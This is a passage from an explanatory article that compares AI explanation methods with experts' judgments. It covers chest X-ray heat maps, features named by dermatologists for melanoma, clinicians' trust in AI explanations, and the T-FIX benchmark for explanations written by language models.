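The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the heat maps' IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists'. Only 14 test images show a lung lesion and only 10 show a pneumothorax, so the results for those two conditions are rough estimates.

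The maps had significantly higher IoU than the human baseline for atelectasis and consolidation. The atelectasis result is odd, because the radiologists' points hit the reference outline far more often than the maps' did. The radiologists evidently knew where the collapsed tissue was but outlined it differently from the reference group. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the baseline group's outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the reference group's. An outline that small cannot have an IoU above 0.68, even if it lies entirely inside the reference. Part of the maps' advantage may therefore come from differences in how the two groups drew outlines.

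Confident predictions came with better heat maps, but the rank correlation between predicted probability and IoU was a modest 0.285 across all findings. Some of this correlation results from how IoU was calculated, because Saporta and colleagues replaced the region with an empty one when the probability fell below a cutoff, and an empty region scores zero if the finding is present. When they used hit rates for detected findings instead, confidence was associated with better localisation for four of the ten findings.

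### How coarse maps lose overlap

A classifier can be excellent at detecting something that its heat maps locate badly. For support devices, the classifier's AUROC was 0.969, meaning it scored a random X-ray with a device higher than a random one without in about 97% of pairs. But its heat maps had a mean IoU of 0.163 with the radiologists' outlines.

This doesn't show that the classifier ignored the devices, because many are thin tubes and wires, and a blob made of large square cells always covers much more than a tube. The hit rate was also low, at 35.5% against 93.3% for the radiologists, but the hottest point of a coarse map can easily land just beside a thin target.

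Saporta and colleagues found the same pattern across findings. They scaled each geometric feature from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate line relating it to IoU. IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest findings to the largest, and fell by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated. It also fell as shapes became less rectangular. When a finding appeared in several places, the heat maps often merged those places into one large area.

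The size of a region limits its IoU even when it is perfectly centred:

maximum IoU = smaller area / larger area

Qiu drew boxes around the hot regions of maps made by class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM. On ChestX-ray14, another public collection, the typical box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits its IoU to at most 0.17. Without changing the classifier or its heat maps, Qiu then raised the cutoff for a hot pixel from half to three quarters of the map's range, which shrank the typical box to 1.45 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 52.7% to 58.6%, while the share reaching 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 5.9%.

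This makes it hard to compare scores between papers. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that the heat maps of a Thai system located 77.9% of lesions at an IoU of 0.5. That is several times Qiu's figure, but the images, findings and procedures all differ. Pneumothorax, which is often a thin strip at the edge of the lung, was again the hardest to locate, at 63.6%.

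IoU also correlates only moderately with radiologists' ratings of heat maps. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heat maps on a five-point scale, and their ratings correlated with IoU at 0.46 and 0.43.

### Guessing from anatomy

Chest X-rays look broadly alike, with the heart near the centre and the lungs on either side. A heat map that always highlights the centre will therefore cover most enlarged hearts, even though it doesn't depend on anything unusual in the image.

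Gosai and colleagues saw this with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They laid a grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell that showed it best. For enlarged hearts, GPT-4o kept choosing central cells and had a hit rate of 89.1%, almost the same as the heat maps' 90.3%. For pleural effusion, whose position varies more, its hit rate was only 16.7%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better on effusions (40.0%) and averaged 49.7% over the nine findings, compared with 59.9% for the heat maps and 80.1% for the radiologists. Because the models already had the diagnosis, these figures measure how well they can point to a disease, not what they would base a diagnosis on.

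Qiu tested heat maps for the same weakness. For each finding, Qiu moved the box drawn from the heat map to the centre of the image, a random position or a position shifted from the original. The map passed only if the box did significantly better in its original position than in the best of these alternatives. On ChestX-ray14, a box in a fixed position located every enlarged heart by one lenient measure, so Qiu excluded that finding.

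On CheXlocalize, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM passed for only two or three of the eight to ten findings that could not already be located with a moved box. Qiu also tested the radiologists' outlines, which passed for four to seven of seven or eight findings. The radiologists' result varied with how Qiu drew the boxes and measured overlap, and with which group of radiologists served as the reference. Their test was also somewhat easier, because it left out findings that only one group had outlined. Even so, the results show that the test can be passed and that much of an ordinary localisation score can come from typical anatomy.

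### Is the classifier or the heat map wrong?

As with text, a low score can come from the classifier, the attribution method or the expert marks. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the classifier or the attribution method caused the low scores in their study. They call a sound classifier with a misleading map the "nightmare scenario", since a hospital might reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

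One way to remove the doubt about the map is to build a classifier whose map is exact. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides each X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each patch independently, and averages the scores, so each patch's contribution to the prediction is known. On the ten findings, the classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same type (AUROC 0.907 against 0.908). Its hit rate was 48.5%, better than the 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network but still far below the radiologists' 81.4%. A faulty attribution method can't explain the remaining gap, so it must come from the patches the classifier relied on or from what the radiologists had outlined.

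In one case, the classifier wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and its map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. Grad-CAM and two other methods highlighted the tube in the ordinary network as well. Saporta and colleagues' main scores would exclude this example because it is a false positive.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took the opposite approach and looked for cases where the model had demonstrably used the marked area. They studied six models that answer written questions about images, and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

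1. The model correctly answered whether the finding was present.
2. Its answer changed after an image editor removed the finding from the marked area.
3. Its answer stayed the same after the editor altered the rest of the image.

Even on these cases, the eleven existing attribution methods did poorly. Masking parts of the image, for example, had an average IoU of 20%, or 26% with a tuned cutoff. On one of the three datasets, the existing method with the highest IoU reached 39% by highlighting almost the entire image. This is good evidence that the attribution methods often fail, although a large box can also contain a lot that the model did not use. The evidence covers a small minority of answers, since only 2.3% of the cases for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were both correct and tied to the marked area.

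A simpler check is to hide the marked area and ask the model again. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) did this for 276 X-rays with a single marked box. Hiding the box changed 37.6% of the correct answers from Gemma-4-26B and 13.3% of those from Qwen3-VL-32B. The figure was only 7.4% for a reference system that works from the image alone, so a low figure doesn't show that a model mostly ignored the disease. The rest of an X-ray may contain enough evidence to support the same answer, as with repeated words in a text.

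### More overlap, less faithfulness

Researchers can also apply the deletion method to an X-ray, hiding one small square at a time, and compare the result with the heat map. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) did this for several models that combine images and text. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, the correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a square was −0.10 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so attention was a very poor guide to which squares affected the model's answer. LLaVA-RAD's correlation was higher, at 0.14, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had little influence for a heat map to show.

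Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no map from these models placed more than 22% of its total value inside the CheXlocalize outlines. This counts less against the models than it seems to, because the study's positive control, an ordinary DenseNet classifier, reached only 21%.

Qiu's own method, PACE, shows that overlap can improve while faithfulness gets worse. It multiplies a classifier's map by a second map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without diagnoses. On ChestX-ray14, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 52.7% for class activation mapping to 63.6% for PACE, but the correlation with the effect of hiding squares fell from 0.22 to 0.15. PACE used information the classifier did not have, which made it better at finding disease but worse at explaining the classifier.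 Qiu chose PACE's settings on the same boxes used to score it, so the gain in overlap may be smaller on other data.

Wienholt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter "R", every other X-ray carries an "L", and a classifier relies only on the letter. A truthful heat map would highlight the letter and never the fracture, so it would score worse than a heat map that highlighted bones at random and sometimes hit a fracture. Real networks have used such letters, which mark the patient's left or right side, to detect pneumonia.

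### An outline shows the disease, not the reasoning

Saporta and colleagues asked radiologists to show where a finding was, but not how they had recognised it. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist outlines the whole heart. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a classifier may need only the heart's edges, since they show how wide it is. This may be why Wienholt and colleagues' exact maps had a hit rate of 26.9% for enlarged hearts. A radiologist also has to judge the heart's width, so the classifier and the radiologist could be using the same evidence despite the low score.

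The evidence can also be the absence of a feature. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the lack of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest.

Eye tracking is another way to record what radiologists use. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, compared radiologists' gaze with the areas marked for 987 findings. In 99.5% of cases the radiologist looked inside the marked area at least once, but the spot they looked at most over the whole reading was inside it in only 40.6%. Much of their gaze elsewhere probably concerned other findings. When Lee and colleagues counted only the gaze from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist began a sentence about the finding until the sentence ended, the most-viewed spot was inside the marked area in 62.1% of cases.

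Typical anatomy also complicates comparisons with radiologists' gaze. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used 91 X-rays that five radiologists had each read. One radiologist's gaze had a correlation of 0.632 with the average of the other four, but a plain outline of the lung area scored 0.637. The researchers therefore subtracted from each map's score its correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays. This left 0.028 for the radiologists and 0.029 for the best Grad-CAM maps. The maps matched the radiologists only because the radiologists' gaze had so little in common beyond the usual pattern. On a second corrected measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologists scored 0.558 and the maps 0.529.

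## Skin lesions: comparing named features with dermatologists' choices

Dermatology has standard terms for the visible signs of melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths, so dermatologists can often name what they saw as well as mark where they saw it. A radiologist's outline shows only where the disease is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to choose these signs from a fixed list and mark their locations. They also built a system that names and locates features from the same list, so they could compare its reasons directly with the clinicians'.

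The task was to tell melanomas from nevi (moles) in magnified images of the skin. The list has ten features of melanoma, such as grey patterns or blood vessels of several different shapes, and eight of nevi, such as a single pattern in a single colour. In all, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, completed three phases at least two weeks apart. Each clinician saw the same 15 images in every phase:

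1. They diagnosed the lesions without help, chose features from the list and marked their location.
2. They diagnosed the lesions again, this time with the system's diagnosis.
3. They diagnosed them once more, with both the system's diagnosis and its explanation.

The comparison of reasons uses only the clinicians' choices from the first phase, before they had seen anything from the system.

### A system trained to give dermatologists' reasons

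For training, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of lesions with a biopsy-confirmed diagnosis. The system uses a neural network to predict which features are present, then applies a fixed rule that diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%. An ordinary classifier of the same type, trained without the annotations, reached 80%.

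The rule makes the explanation faithful in one respect, because the named features determine the diagnosis. It doesn't guarantee that the network recognises each feature as a dermatologist would. It might report "grey patterns" because of a shadow at the edge of the image, for example. To discourage this, training also rewarded the network for looking in the right place:

total loss = feature loss + 10 · location loss

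The location loss falls as the heat map for a feature overlaps more with the region the dermatologists marked. The network was therefore trained to agree with dermatologists on both the features and their location, so high agreement on new images wouldn't show that a network trained only on diagnoses would arrive at the same reasons. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that, with this approach, the system may miss useful patterns that people don't notice.

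The annotators also knew the correct diagnosis, unlike the clinicians in the first phase. Someone who knows a lesion is a melanoma can keep looking until they find features of melanoma. The system thus learned reasons people gave in hindsight, and the test compared these with those given by people who were still unsure.

### The Dice coefficient

Chanda and colleagues measured agreement with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient. If C is the set of features the clinician chose and S is the set the system named, then

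Dice = 2 · |C ∩ S| / (|C| + |S|)

This is the same formula as token F1, with features in place of words. Suppose a clinician chooses grey patterns, thick lines and black dots at the edge, and the system names grey patterns and white lines. The two lists share one feature, so the coefficient is 2 · 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.40. With such short lists, the score changes in large steps. If each list has only one feature, the score can only be 0 or 1.

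| Comparison | Number | Average Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and system, both said melanoma | 366 | 0.46 |
| Clinician and system, both said nevus | 505 | 0.23 |
| Clinician and system, all cases | 1,089 | 0.27 |
| Two clinicians, all cases | 5,165 | 0.28 |

The median overlap was about zero, both between clinicians and the system and between pairs of clinicians, so the two sides shared no features in roughly half of the comparisons.

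The first two rows leave 218 cases in which the clinician and the system gave different diagnoses. The averages imply a coefficient of only about 0.04 for these cases. A low value is expected because every feature on the list belongs to either melanoma or nevus.

The low score for nevi has a more specific cause. The system's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that looks like a melanoma. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and Chanda and colleagues counted a feature as present if any annotator chose it, so that person's choices shaped the training data. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with the explanation. Calling a lesion a melanoma simulator is also much easier after a biopsy has shown that it is harmless.

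### When the model matches a low human baseline

Chanda and colleagues describe the result as strong alignment between the system and clinicians. The scores of 0.27 and 0.28 support a weaker conclusion, that the system's features differed from a clinician's about as much as two clinicians' features differed from each other. This evidence doesn't justify calling the system's reasons wrong, but with scores this low, the system and clinicians may choose features in very different ways.

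A low baseline can also be easy to match. Suppose five clinicians each choose one feature for a lesion, three choosing grey patterns and two choosing white lines. Four of the ten pairs of clinicians agree, so the average agreement between clinicians is 0.40. A system that named grey patterns for every lesion, without looking at the image, would match three of the five clinicians and score 0.60. The study's main results don't include a comparison with a system that always names the most popular features.

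As with the two human rights specialists, a system that had learned what dermatologists have in common should do better than the human baseline.

The baseline is hard to interpret because it includes pairs of clinicians who disagreed about the diagnosis. The clinicians' balanced accuracy without help was 66.2%, so there must have been many such pairs, and they would rarely have shared a feature. Clinicians who gave the same diagnosis probably had a feature agreement above 0.28. Without separate baselines for melanomas and nevi, we can't tell whether the system's 0.46 and 0.23 are good or bad by human standards.

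Other studies have also found low agreement on such features. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues note in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (2022) that reading these images can be subjective and depends heavily on experience. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023) found that experts agreed least about dots and globules and most about network structures and vessels. However, experts as a group agreed well with a large group of untrained people. Pooling many people's choices may therefore give a more stable reference than any one expert's, at least for features that untrained people can learn to see.

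### Where the clinicians and the system looked

Chanda and colleagues also compared the regions the clinicians marked with the system's Grad-CAM heat maps, much as the chest X-ray studies did. The average pixel-level Dice coefficient was 0.48 for the system and 0.39 for the ordinary classifier. They found a similar advantage with six of the eight network architectures they tried.

Only the paper's own system was rewarded for matching the regions dermatologists marked, so it likely had some advantage. The comparison also lacks a human baseline, because the paper doesn't report how much the regions marked by different clinicians overlap. A score of 0.48 could be close to human agreement or well below it.

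They also found that their system's average heat map value was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary classifier. They interpret this as evidence that their system relies less on irrelevant details such as surgical ink marks, which usually lie outside the lesion. But the films and clothing experiments showed that training a map to highlight the right area can change the map more than it changes the evidence behind the prediction. A more direct test would add ink marks to many images and count how often the diagnosis changed.

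### Rating a finished heat map

Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, produced five kinds of heat map for each of 100 melanomas that a classifier had diagnosed correctly. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, graded each lesion from 0 to 2 for asymmetry, irregular borders and variety of colour. They then graded the heat maps without knowing which method had produced them.

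For asymmetry and borders, equal grades counted as total agreement, a difference of one as partial agreement, and a difference of two as no agreement. The dermatologists assessed colour differently because every heat map is colourful. They imagined a heat map of the lesion's most abnormal colours and judged how well the actual heat map matched it.

| Method | Total agreement, asymmetry | Total agreement, border | Total agreement, colour | Total agreement, overall | No agreement, overall |
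|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 52.5% | 32.6% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 6.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.5% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 36.6% | 12.0% |
| LIME | 57.5% | 34.7% | 14.5% | 35.6% | 10.2% |
| Eigen-CAM | 26.0% | 32.6% | 37.5% | 32.0% | 13.6% |
| Score-CAM | 38.0% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 30.2% | 15.4% |

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues combine total and partial agreement, which gives Grad-CAM a combined score of 93.6%. This is less impressive than it sounds because partial agreement is very easy to reach on a three-point scale. If both grades were random, they would be equal a third of the time and within one point 78% of the time. A heat map that always received the middle grade would score 100%.

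The asymmetry score has a deeper problem, because an asymmetrical heat map doesn't show that the classifier used asymmetry. A classifier that relied on one dark spot near the edge of a round mole would also produce a lopsided map. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suggest that LIME scored well because it divides images into irregular patches, which almost always makes its maps asymmetrical, as most melanomas are. Eigen-CAM had the best colour score, but it often drew a rectangle over the whole lesion, which covered any abnormal colours.

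The dermatologists in this study recorded general grades for the lesion and then had to decide what each heat map meant. They marked no areas, although a later review, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), describes the study as measuring the overlap between heat maps and areas they had identified.

That leaves room for interpretation, which Chanda and colleagues avoided in their first phase. If a map highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist can usually find something relevant there and assume the classifier used it. A dermatologist who has already marked grey patterns in the upper right can't easily change that answer to fit the map. Recording specific reasons first is therefore a harder test, and it lets researchers measure how often two experts agree before either sees the model's answer.

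Ratings of finished maps are still useful for learning what clinicians want to see. The two dermatologists ranked LIME fourth and fifth out of five because they found its patches hard to interpret, even though it had one of the higher agreement scores.

### Do matching reasons increase trust?

In the second and third phases of Chanda and colleagues' study, the system's diagnosis made the clinicians more accurate, but its explanations added little:

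| Measure | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | n/a | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | n/a | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The increase from 72.3% to 73.2% could easily be due to chance. Explanations had a much clearer effect on the clinicians' attitudes, raising their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system's by about 18% compared with the second phase. Some of these increases may have come from seeing the same lesions a third time, since everyone went through the phases in the same order.

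Chanda and colleagues expected clinicians to trust the system more when its features matched their own. They tested this only on cases where the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis, because agreement on the diagnosis itself had a large effect on trust (7.6 out of 10 when they agreed, 4.8 when they disagreed). The correlation between trust and the Dice coefficient was 0.087 over all these cases, 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi.

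In the second phase, when the clinicians saw no explanations, the correlation was −0.05 and not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the easiness of some lesions produced both more trust and more overlap. But the relationship is weak even for melanomas, where a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in how cases ranked on trust. The negative correlation for nevi may reflect the many unconvincing "melanoma simulator" explanations.

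### Being persuaded and being right

Greater trust helps patients only if clinicians follow the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. With explanations, clinicians' agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval was −1.2 to 10.9. Since the system was right about 81% of the time, the overall figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose by only about 2 points, from roughly 80% to 82%. These results give no sign that the explanations helped clinicians tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

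Matching reasons alone don't show that the reasons are correct. If a clinician and the system both mistake a harmless grey area for a sign of melanoma, their Dice coefficient is 1, and the match could falsely reassure the clinician.

A follow-up had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. They suggest that showing only the explanation the system was most confident about helped, because seeing several at once may have confused people in the earlier study. The phases again came in a fixed order, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

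In the new system, the named features no longer determine the diagnosis through a fixed rule. To improve accuracy, the researchers added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis directly, and they trained it partly on images without annotations. The named features come from another output of the same network. The system could therefore name features that a dermatologist would accept but base its diagnosis on something else, which would make its explanation unfaithful.

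The same study tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using webcams for 51 of them and a dedicated device for the other 25. The dermatologists made more fixations (brief pauses of the eyes on one spot) when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, 19.6 against 14.2 without explanations and 22.7 against 16.7 with them. They evidently looked harder at cases of disagreement. The counts may be higher with explanations only because there was more on the screen to read. When the system was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to the number of fixations. Chanda and colleagues note that eye tracking doesn't reveal why someone looked at a spot, so it can't show whether a dermatologist was checking an explanation or accepting it.

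Apparently good reasons can persuade physicians to change their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians written questions about skin diseases, then showed them a language model's answer and the passages from medical texts it cited in support. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the answer, then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

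The researchers also looked separately at cases where the physician and the model had disagreed and one of them was right:

| Situation | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

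A supporting passage helped physicians correct their own mistakes but also led them to abandon correct answers. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The physicians may also have been less sure of their answers to those questions from the start.

HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes similar results from a study in *Nature Medicine*. Explanations from language models increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague explanations more convincing. Clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. People also relied on the model more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

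Having the clinician and the system diagnose independently may work better than showing the clinician the system's explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the 2024 data to simulate this, with a second clinician deciding whenever the two disagreed. This would have raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, whereas explanations had brought no improvement over the system's diagnosis alone. The method needs no explanations, but it needs a second clinician for every disagreement, which meant between 22% and 49% of cases across the ten datasets they studied.

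### Agreeing with experts' mistakes

A system can also match experts because it has learned their mistakes. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images whose features were named by dermatologists. For the same disease, the annotators recorded erythema, or redness, less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. At that ratio, if they had recorded it in 60% of the images of light skin, they would have recorded it in about 20% of the images of dark skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the annotators may have missed it in many of these images. A model trained on their annotations repeated the pattern on new images. Wherever the annotators had missed redness, the model would tend to miss it too, and a Dice coefficient would count this as agreement.

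Experts can also share errors about the diagnosis. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, collected 190 images that five types of neural network all misclassified, and showed them to six dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnoses had a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.61 for images the networks classified correctly. Their agreement with each other also fell, from 0.46 to 0.28, but remained well above chance. Some of the images were blurred, which explains part of the difficulty. On images like these, a system could agree with dermatologists as well as they agree with each other and still be wrong most of the time.

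## Explanations written by language models: scoring claims against experts' criteria

A large language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, so researchers don't need an attribution method to obtain a reason. But overlap scores don't work on these explanations because they ignore meaning. If a doctor marks "HR 118" in a hospital record and the model writes "the patient's heart is beating too fast", the token F1 is zero. An explanation can also combine several facts or state a conclusion that appears nowhere in the input. And if the input is a photograph or a heart trace, experts have no words to mark.

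Experts can list what matters for a task once, and any number of explanations can then be checked against the list. This takes less work than having experts write a reference explanation for every item, and it allows for two good explanations of the same case citing different facts. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) did this for seven tasks in *T-FIX*, using a language model to do the checking. They measure "expert alignment", meaning how far the claims in an explanation reflect what experts in the field consider relevant.

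### FIX: scoring groups of pixels or words

T-FIX builds on an earlier benchmark, FIX (Features Interpretable to eXperts). Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The FIX Benchmark* that single pixels and words are often too small to mean much to an expert, who thinks in terms of organs or phrases. FIX therefore scores methods that divide an input into groups of features.

For surgery images and chest X-rays, each group's score is its IoU with the most similar reference region. Surgeons outlined the organs in the surgery images, but the X-ray regions came from a pretrained model. For the other four datasets, experts helped design a scoring formula. On maps of matter in the universe, for instance, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only the empty regions called voids. Each pixel or word receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or zero if no group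 does. The FIX score is the average of these values over the whole input.

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. Their results show why such scores need a baseline. On the surgery images, the best method for dividing up the image scored 0.364, but treating the entire image as one group scored 0.465. The IoU of that group with an organ is the organ's share of the picture, so one large organ is enough for a good score. On the maps of matter, the best method scored 0.559 and random groups scored 0.551.

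### Criteria in place of annotations for each item

T-FIX has 100 examples for each of its seven tasks:

| Field | Task | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 6 |
| Cosmology | Identify an astronomical object, such as a type of supernova, from its changing brightness | 7 |
| Psychology | Rate the politeness of a comment in one of four languages | 19 |
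| Psychology | Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 18 |
| Medicine | Show where it is safe to cut during gallbladder surgery | 9 |
| Medicine | Predict cardiac arrest within five minutes from a heart trace | 10 |
| Medicine | Predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours | 9 |

Havaldar and colleagues asked o3 deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the literature, to draft the criteria with citations. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined others. They left about 90% of the draft unchanged. One of the sepsis criteria is a blood lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L, which suggests that the tissues are getting too little blood.

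The list can score explanations that nobody had seen when the experts wrote it, unlike marks on individual records. Experts who disagree can also add or remove criteria. But a general list can include reasons that work as shortcuts. For example, another sepsis criterion is that a doctor ordered antibiotics or blood cultures within two hours. This is good evidence, but it reflects the doctor's suspicion, and a hospital would presumably want a warning before that. The orders also help define which patients count as sepsis cases in the data.

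### From an explanation to a score

The models explain each answer in three to five sentences. A second language model, GPT-5-mini in the main results, then scores the explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects any claim that the input doesn't support or that doesn't help to explain the answer.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims and rates them as a group: 1 if they fully capture the criterion, 0.5 if they do so partly, and 0 if they miss or contradict it.
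4. Each claim receives the best score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims, including the rejected ones.

In symbols, for an explanation with n claims:

score of claim i = max over criteria k whose groups contain claim i of score(k)

T-FIX score = (1/n) · sum of the claim scores

A claim that belongs to no group scores 0. Suppose a model predicts sepsis for a 71-year-old and makes five claims:

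| Claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 39.0 °C | With the heart rate, fully meets a criterion that needs two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | As above | 1 |
| The patient is elderly | Partly matches the criterion "aged 65 or over" | 0.5 |
| The patient looks distressed | Rejected, because the record doesn't mention it | 0 |
| The patient received a drug for nausea | In the record, but matches no criterion | 0 |

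The average is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

Havaldar and colleagues first scored claims one at a time, but grouped them after the experts pointed out that a fever alone doesn't meet the criterion for inflammation, while a fever and a fast heart rate together do. The heart rate also relates to another criterion, the shock index, which is heart rate divided by blood pressure. Without the blood pressure, it might score only 0.5 there. Because the method takes the best score, this weaker match doesn't count against the claim.

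On average, the second step rejects 23% of claims. A low score can therefore mean that a model invented facts, padded its explanation, or cited real facts that experts would ignore.

A model can also raise its score by making fewer claims. Without its last two claims, the explanation above would score 0.83, and with only the first two it would score 1. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, also measures what an explanation leaves out. A language model matches the claims to the patterns in a reference explanation, and any omitted patterns lower the F1 score. Measuring omissions is harder with T-FIX because many criteria won't apply to a given case. Havaldar and colleagues note that most good explanations use only three to five criteria.

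### Results for six models

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested six models with four kinds of prompt. The table shows the results on three tasks when the prompt asked only for an answer and an explanation. For the maps, lower error is better. For surgery, overlap is the IoU between the regions the model chose and those the surgeons marked.

| Model | Maps: alignment | Maps: error | Surgery: alignment | Surgery: overlap | Emotion: alignment | Emotion: accuracy |
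|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 0.901 | 0.060 | 0.538 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.844 | 0.048 | 0.757 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.774 | 0.035 | 0.753 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.742 | 0.040 | 0.677 | 0.290 | 0.881 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.801 | 0.097 | 0.697 | 0.216 | 0.888 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.836 | 0.081 | 0.685 | 0.201 | 0.900 | 31% |

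Scores in cosmology and psychology were generally higher than in medicine. Sepsis was the hardest task, with scores from 0.30 to 0.56 across all models and prompts. The highest score for surgery was 0.772. All six models have successors, but these seem to have no published T-FIX scores.

The sepsis scores may be low partly because of how the experts wrote the criteria. All nine describe signs of high risk, but half of the patients in the test were not at high risk. If a model correctly predicts "no sepsis" and cites a normal lactate level, the scorer could give that claim 0 for contradicting the lactate criterion. The map criteria cover both answers, for example by linking strong contrast to one and weak contrast to the other. Comparing sepsis scores for "yes" and "no" predictions would show whether the one-sided criteria lower the scores.

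More elaborate prompts, such as asking the model to reason step by step or to question itself, did not reliably raise scores. In an earlier round of tests in September 2025, self-questioning raised GPT-4o's surgery score from 0.236 to 0.299 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's maps score from 0.454 to 0.223. That round also produced much lower scores on the maps and emotions, but it used GPT-4o as the scorer, so the later increase doesn't show that models have become better at explaining.

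Expert alignment also did not consistently rise with accuracy. On the maps, the two Claude models made the smallest errors but had the lowest alignment. On emotions, GPT-5-mini was the most accurate and had the lowest alignment, though the differences in alignment were small. On astronomical objects, no model identified more than 24% correctly, yet average alignment never fell below 0.537. A claim that the brightness rises quickly and fades slowly matches one of the criteria whichever type of object the model then names.

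Havaldar and colleagues also compared alignment with accuracy across the 100 examples within each task, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They conclude that the two are largely independent. With 100 examples, they would have had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so there could still be a weak link. Scoring errors would also make any link look weaker. In the cardiac task, the labels may also help explain the lack of correlation. A patient counts as positive if at least three vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, were outside set limits within two minutes. The experts' criteria are about cardiac arrest itself, so a model could follow them well and still predict these labels badly.

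### How reliable is the scoring model?

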